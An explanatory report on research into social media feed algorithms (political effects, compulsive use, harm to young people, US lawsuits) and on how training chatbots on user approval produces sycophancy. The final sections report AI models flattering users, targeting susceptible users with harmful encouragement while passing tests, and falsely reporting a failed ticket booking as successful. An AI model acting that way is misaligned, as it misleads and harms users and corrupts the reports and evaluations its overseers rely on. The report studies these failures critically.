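Such questions are hard to settle because, as Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Later researchers worked without it by using settings open to any user, or browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it.

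### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed before the study and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off.

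Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Those who switched scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index of views on policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. Those who switched also viewed the Ukrainian president less favourably. Their party allegiance and affective polarization did not change.

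Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. That comparison had about three times as many participants (3,759 versus 1,206), so a small sample is unlikely to be the reason.

The contents of the feeds suggest a mechanism. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, whose share was 11.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent in the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows, which would explain why doing so did not change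 opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts. The results held after adjustments for age, education and similar traits, but these adjustments could not account for unmeasured traits. The shift also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged.

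The experiment does not establish why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump about a year later, and the researchers say the effects may depend on an owner's preferences. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. The reason matters because the AI Act's election entry depends on what the provider intends.

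### Changing particular kinds of post

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of only one type of content. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed several forms of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as distrust of opponents or support for political violence, and moved those posts up or down in X's "For You" feed.

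The study (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024 preprint) ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, whose feeds were unchanged for the first three days. One group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and by the end felt 2.11 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. Another group saw 23 percent more hostile posts and felt 2.48 points colder. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but these effects had faded by the final survey.

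This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility. The margins of error were wide (0.15 to 4.06 points for the first group), but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were responsible. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably guessed what result the researchers wanted. The experiment does not measure how much hostility X's own algorithm adds, because both control groups used that algorithm.

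Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources, a fourth showed political posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth showed posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

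Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The clearest individual effects came from adding news and from combining constructive posts with less outrage. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

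With less hostile ranking, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. At least on X, the existing ranking does not seem to maximize the time people spend, and a platform might be able to reduce hostility without reducing that time. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Many participants also dropped out before the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

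Two other projects had similar findings. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network where outsiders can run their own feeds. A ranking that showed people less extreme content gave them a more accurate picture of what others considered normal, without making the platform less enjoyable. In *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, University of Copenhagen researchers also concluded that feeds need not divide or mislead people.

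### How the results could all be right

The field experiments differ in what they changed as well as in what they found.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | Up to 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes or polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | More conservative views on issues, no change in polarization |
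| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.11 points warmer towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

Neither experiment that turned an algorithm off found a political effect. We would expect this if much of the algorithm's effect comes early, from changing whom people follow. Experiments that had people leave Facebook fit this explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well. One in 2018 reduced polarization. Another in 2020 reduced people's reported support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to turn an algorithm on for new users of Facebook or Instagram, as Gauthier's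 team did for X users who had been on the chronological feed.

The results also depend on which outcomes the studies measured. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. That would explain why the X experiment changed views on Trump's legal troubles but not party allegiance. It does not explain why feelings about the other party changed in the studies that targeted hostile posts. The more likely reason is that those studies changed hostile content directly, while switching between chronological and algorithmic ranking changes it along with much else in the feed.

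All the measured effects are small. Piccardi's team equates its result with about three years of the average rise in American partisan hostility, but that rise is only about 0.6 points a year. The effects do not seem to build up quickly, since months of altered ranking in Stray's study moved feelings about as much as a week did in Piccardi's. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different rankings and slightly different measures. None of these experiments shows that a feed has changed the outcome of an election.

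Feed experiments may underestimate the total effect of ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post also learn from ranking what kind of message spreads, which changes what everyone can see. If politicians learn that insults reach more voters, they may post more insults, which will also appear in chronological feeds. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered viewers cannot detect this, because its treatment and control groups draw on the same supply of posts. To detect it, a platform would probably have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities at different times, then compare what people post as well as what they believe.

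## Compulsive use of feeds and harm to young people

Changing which posts ranked highly in feeds shifted adults' political feelings only slightly. For young people, the concerns are that many seem to spend longer on feeds than they want to, and that some of what they see there may damage their health. The ranking system can contribute to both problems, but so can notifications, like counts, other users and the posts themselves.

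### Why it is hard to stop scrolling

A newspaper has a last page, and the end of a television programme gives the viewer a moment to decide whether to watch another. Social media apps have several features that remove such stopping points or bring people back:

- Endless scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the screen.
- Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes, so carrying on takes no decision and stopping does.
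- Notifications start new sessions, for example by telling someone who has put the phone away that a classmate has commented on her photo.
- Variable rewards are pleasant results that arrive unpredictably. Most posts are dull and a few are delightful, and the user cannot tell which will come next.

The idea of variable rewards comes from animal experiments. Rats that had received food unpredictably for pressing a lever kept pressing longer after the food stopped than rats that had received it every time. Critics compare feeds to slot machines for this reason, though it is less certain that unpredictability itself keeps people scrolling.

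All of these features work better with a personalised ranker. A chronological feed of fifty followed accounts runs out once the user has caught up, however smoothly it scrolls. A ranker that draws on the whole platform can nearly always find another post that the user will probably watch. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the ranker can select more "moreish" items, and autoplay makes every item more moreish.

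A feature can hold someone's attention without harming them. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish features that are merely engaging from addictive ones, which they define as features that people use in the moment but would choose to do without if they were deciding in advance. A good drama series and a stream of autoplaying clips may each keep someone watching for an extra hour in the evening, but perhaps the viewer would have blocked only the clips that morning.

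### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists usually define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Using something today makes a person use more of it later, and they use more than they would have chosen in advance. Psychiatrists have not agreed on a definition of social media addiction. The main American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no equivalent for social media. According to the European Parliament's *Report on the protection of minors online* (2025), one in four children and young people show "problematic" smartphone use that mirrors addiction, but this describes behaviour and is not a diagnosis.

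To measure both components, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

The first treatment tested for habit. For three weeks, the researchers paid participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Without any habit, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

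The second treatment tested self-control. Participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not immediately override. Although they received no reward for doing so, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit, because they could stop without one. These participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool.

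The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the effect of the time limits because habit amplifies each lapse. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how. Suppose that every extra minute of use leads, through habit, to h further minutes later on. Those minutes also feed the habit, so the total is:

total excess use = direct excess use / (1 − h)

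With a direct effect of 22 minutes and h = 0.54, the total is about 48 minutes. The full model also accounts for people's failure to anticipate their habits and depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade.

Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A uniform time limit would therefore do little for the first group and might not be enough for the second.

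The estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers walked participants through setting their limits, and a tool that people had to find in a settings menu would probably achieve less. But the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to resemble American adults more closely. The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms. The six apps included web browsers, which do not have a ranked feed, so the 31 percent is not an estimate of what rankers cause.

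Overuse also does not mean that people would be better off without the apps, since they can regret some of their use and still value the rest. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. Other estimates of the value that users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

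### What happened when people left Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on leaving social media, which ran for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for all six weeks, and paid the others $25 to stay off for just the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

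Leaving Facebook improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. The Facebook and Instagram effects are about 22 percent and 15 percent as large, respectively, as the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The Instagram effect did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for testing many outcomes.

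Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. This fits the common concern about Instagram and young women, but the comparison was not planned in advance and the differences between groups could be due to chance, so the result deserves a dedicated study.

People who left Instagram spent as much time on their phones as before, because they moved to other apps. People who left Facebook spent only about nine minutes a day less on their phones. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and it could miss a harm common to all of them. It also provides little evidence about people who would not leave for $25 a week. Fewer than one percent of the people Meta invited joined the study. Some co-authors worked for Meta, though the project's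 terms did not allow the company to block publication.

In the earlier Digital Addiction experiment, paying people to cut their use improved overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. Across both experiments, the evidence that adults use social media more than they intend is much stronger than the evidence that this makes them unhappy.

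### The dispute over adolescents

Young people's mental health has worsened in the United States, where a standard measure of psychological distress rose by 0.37 standard deviations among 18- to 24-year-olds between 2008 and 2022. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes much of the decline to smartphones and social media, but the psychologist Candice Odgers and others think the evidence does not support this. The timing alone cannot establish the cause, because many other things changed over the same years.

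Much of the argument has been about correlations. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in 2022, separating social media from other screen use and girls from boys. They found correlations of around 0.2 for girls. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so 0.2 corresponds to about 4 percent, ten times the earlier figure.

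Both calculations can be right, because they measure different things. Averaging Instagram with television and homework on a laptop will dilute any effect Instagram has. But a correlation of 0.2 among girls does not show that Instagram makes them unhappy, since unhappy girls may spend more time on it.

Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10 to test whether increases in social media use come before depressive symptoms or after them. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later. Higher depressive symptoms did not predict more social media use the following year. Comparing children with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as family background, but not of things that change, such as a move to a new school where a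 child is both lonelier and more often online.

The best causal evidence for Haidt's view comes from Facebook's opening to American colleges, one group at a time, from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after Facebook reached each college, and estimated that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Students on each campus joined at roughly the same time, so the study captures effects on a community that experiments with scattered individuals miss.

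Sceptics point to the experiments. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch object that the pool includes experiments with breaks of a few days or less, when people may be in withdrawal, and that longer breaks show more benefit. This objection has some merit, but even the six-week experiment with Facebook and Instagram found only small effects on average, and all its participants were adults.

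A stronger reply is that people in these experiments leave while their friends stay, so losing touch may offset any benefit of leaving. In research that Allcott and colleagues cite, users valued social media positively when it was considered on its own, but its net value was negative once the researchers counted the costs to people who stay off it. Some people may be on a platform mainly because everyone else is, and would prefer that it did not exist.

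The two sides report effect sizes that are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. These are consistent with a small average harm that is larger for some girls and young women. They do not establish that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. A committee of the US National Academies similarly concluded in 2023 that research did not support a causal link at the population level. The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a long experiment with groups of friends under 18.

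### What the ranker adds

Even firm proof that a platform harms teenagers would not show that its ranking algorithm causes the harm. Facebook had no news feed when it reached those colleges, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so a ranking algorithm cannot have harmed the students there. Braghieri's team suspect the cause was unfavourable comparison with other students, which requires only profiles and photographs.

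A useful test is whether a problem would go away if the platform switched to a chronological feed of accounts the user follows.

| Source of harm | Example | Would a chronological feed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Ever more diet videos from strangers after a user watches a few | Mostly |
| Interface | Autoplay, or a notification at 2 a.m. | No |
| Social features | A public count showing that a photo got three likes | No |
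| Other users | Bullying by classmates, or sexual messages from an adult | No |
| Posts the user seeks out | Following an account that glorifies self-harm | No |

Experiments with adults provide some evidence on the first row. People whom researchers moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, so ranking increases use. But Stray's team found no effect on well-being from any of its five alternative rankings. At least for the average adult, ranking may affect time spent more than well-being.

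The EU could move the system that ranks a feed to a higher risk tier, but the AI Act would still not cover a like counter, because it is not an AI system.

### Self-harm and eating-disorder content

An average can hide a ranker's large effect on a small group of users. Most users who pause on a post about self-harm will move on. But a ranker that treats the pause as interest may show more such posts to the few who linger, and they are the users most likely to be in danger.

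The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested TikTok for *Deadly by Design* (2022). Its researchers opened eight accounts in four countries, all registered as 13-year-old girls, and recorded the first half hour of videos on each. They paused on and liked any video about body image or mental health. TikTok recommended suicide content to one account within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content to one within 8 minutes. The four accounts with usernames that referred to losing weight received about 12 times as many self-harm and suicide videos as the other four.

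The audit shows that a new account could reach such material very quickly without searching for it. The researchers liked every relevant video and had no comparison accounts that skipped them, so the audit cannot measure how often real teenagers reach it. TikTok also objected that the group had counted videos about recovery along with harmful ones. With only eight accounts, the comparison between usernames is weak evidence.

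In research that became public in October 2025, Meta staff asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what each had seen there over three months. Posts that the staff called "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5 percent of what the most dissatisfied teenagers saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the rest. The staff noted that this did not establish cause. Teenagers who dislike their bodies may look for such posts, and the posts may make them feel worse. A ranker that responds by showing them more of these posts could strengthen that effect.

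The best-known individual case is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that this content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her asking.

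An inquest establishes how someone died and does not decide legal liability. Walker had an unusually detailed record of what one girl saw, so his finding carries more weight than an allegation. But no one could observe what would have happened if the feed had stopped showing her such posts, and she had also sought some of them out.

### Company documents and the US trials

Many of the American lawsuits use evidence of what the companies knew. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research, including a slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and it relied on their own judgment of the cause. Meta replied that for 11 of 12 problems in the same research, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls struggling with the problem said that Instagram helped than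 said that it made things worse.

A second document describes an experiment by Meta. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, the company found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of suppressing the result. Meta said it stopped the project because the method was flawed, since participants' expectations could have influenced their answers. The objection is reasonable, though the larger experiment before the 2020 election also found that people felt better after they stopped using Facebook.

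Two juries reached verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

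Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay because Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so a claim about harmful posts would probably have failed. The verdict is therefore about design, and the jury did not have to estimate how much the posts themselves contributed. The trial judge refused in June to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed in July. No decision on the appeals appears to have come out by early December. One likely issue on appeal is whether a feature such as autoplay can harm anyone independently of the videos it plays.

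The New Mexico case was mainly about deception. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August a judge added $567 million and ordered protective measures (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). This verdict is weaker evidence than the one in Los Angeles that the platforms made anyone ill, because a company can mislead the public about a risk of any size.

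The other prominent cases ended without a verdict. Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with a Kentucky school district that wanted them to pay the costs of a mental health crisis among its pupils (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November, after Meta and then Snap settled with the two plaintiffs. Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

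The trial in the largest case, which US states brought against Meta in federal court, lasted just over a week before Meta agreed to settle. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told jurors that the company put profit before safety and focused on how long and how often people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record. Meta puts the settlement at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas. About $5 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making their own payments.

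*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) sets out the terms, which mostly concern the interface and social features. Unless a parent lifts the restrictions, users under 18 will have a limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will also block notifications at night and during school hours by default, hide the number of likes from these users and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Only one of the main terms concerns the ranker, and it will let teenagers choose a feed that is not personalised.

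That choice may have little effect, since few people change a default, and those who struggle most to stop may be the least likely to switch. The time limits apply to everyone under 18 whose age Meta detects, whatever the cause of their overuse. The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it. If it takes effect, an independent auditor will assess how well the measures work, and this could provide some of the missing evidence on users under 18.

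## How training on user approval produces flattery

Unlike a feed ranker, which selects from other people's posts, a chatbot writes its own answers. Its provider can still train it on people's approval of those answers, a signal close to engagement. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so this training can cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users in ways that make its answers less accurate or work against the users' interests.

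### From ratings to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Its provider then usually trains it further with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater compares two answers and picks the better one.
3. The provider fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
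4. The provider adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons, in which r is an answer's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Two answers with equal scores are each chosen half the time. If raters choose A 55 percent of the time, the formula puts A's score ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, above B's. The difference is the same whether raters chose A because it was more accurate or because it agreed with them.

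When adjusting the language model, the provider looks for the best value of:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance term, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. A higher β means that the provider pursues reward harder. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem:

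new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user 80 percent of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, by 55 to 45, so agreeing answers score 0.2 higher. The odds of agreement start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.2β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
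|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

The raters' preference is equally weak in every row, but with strong enough optimization for reward, the model ends up agreeing almost every time. If raters had instead preferred corrections by 55 to 45, training at β = 10 would have cut agreement to about 3 percent. A model that agreed only once in 1,000 answers before this training would still agree less than 1 percent of the time at β = 10, so facts that a model has learned firmly are fairly safe.

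Because answers vary in quality, agreeing with users can win most comparisons yet earn less reward on average than correcting them. For example, if 55 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine comparisons and 99 percent prefer the correction in a tenth, the correction earns the higher average reward.

Shapira's team tested whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction by adding a user's wrong guess or challenge to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers had a language model write more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the kept answers became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Training on ratings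 can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

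On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

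Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who compared it with the old model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

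The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in such a trial.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour.

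These accounts come from OpenAI, which did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. They are still fairly credible, because OpenAI was admitting a mistake and its explanation fits the mathematics. The update did not change ChatGPT's intended use, so it would not have changed its risk tier.

### Targeting the users who respond to it

A model trained on user feedback might learn to flatter only some people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rated it higher when it encouraged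 them.

Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Some versions described these users as gullible, but the result did not depend on that.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than before. A model that misbehaves with every susceptible user would still behave well in 98 percent of conversations. Nobody has measured what share of ChatGPT's users are similarly susceptible, but 2 percent of its users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

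The training also produced deception. In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users rated that answer highly.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in their experiment and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that such targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but not that any commercial chatbot does it. Companies would also normally include other reward signals in training, as OpenAI did.

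### How flattering advice affects people

In one case from a study of AI advice, someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins asked whether this was acceptable. The top-voted reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

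*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also sided with the user in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had judged that the user was in the wrong, and endorsed 47 percent of actions such as deceiving someone or breaking the law.

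The 51 percent figure compares with a human rate of zero only because the researchers selected disputes in which the top human comment blamed the user. Individual people would sometimes disagree with that comment too, although the researchers found similar results using other human judgments as the baseline. The figures for general advice and harmful actions exclude neutral answers. For general advice, this left a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model.

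The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than those who talked to a critical version. They were also 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of people given flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those given critical advice.

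Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. A provider that measures ratings or return visits therefore has a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much flattery affected the two groups. The AI Act's chatbot notice therefore probably does little to protect people from flattery, though it may have other uses.

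These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. The critical chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

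### Warmth without ratings

Sycophancy can also develop without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer while keeping their content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

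The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Errors rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across the tests, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

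Training in general does not seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on the knowledge test. A provider relying on those tests could therefore miss the problem.

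The likely explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and models learn both habits from human text. A commercial provider with more elaborate training might separate the two habits. But many small companies that build AI companions adapt existing models using much the same method as this experiment.

### Sycophancy in newer models

The models in Cheng's study date from 2025 or earlier. Tang, Wei and colleagues' *SPINE* (September 2026) tested four newer commercial models in much longer arguments. A language model played a mistaken user who never gave way and offered a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. Each of the 200 opening questions was based on either a false factual claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or a stereotype. A tested model failed if it stated the claim or stereotype as a general truth.

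| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The failures on false claims include the 2 to 8 percent of questions where a model's first answer was not the correct position. In nearly all the other failures, the model first answered correctly and later gave up that answer.

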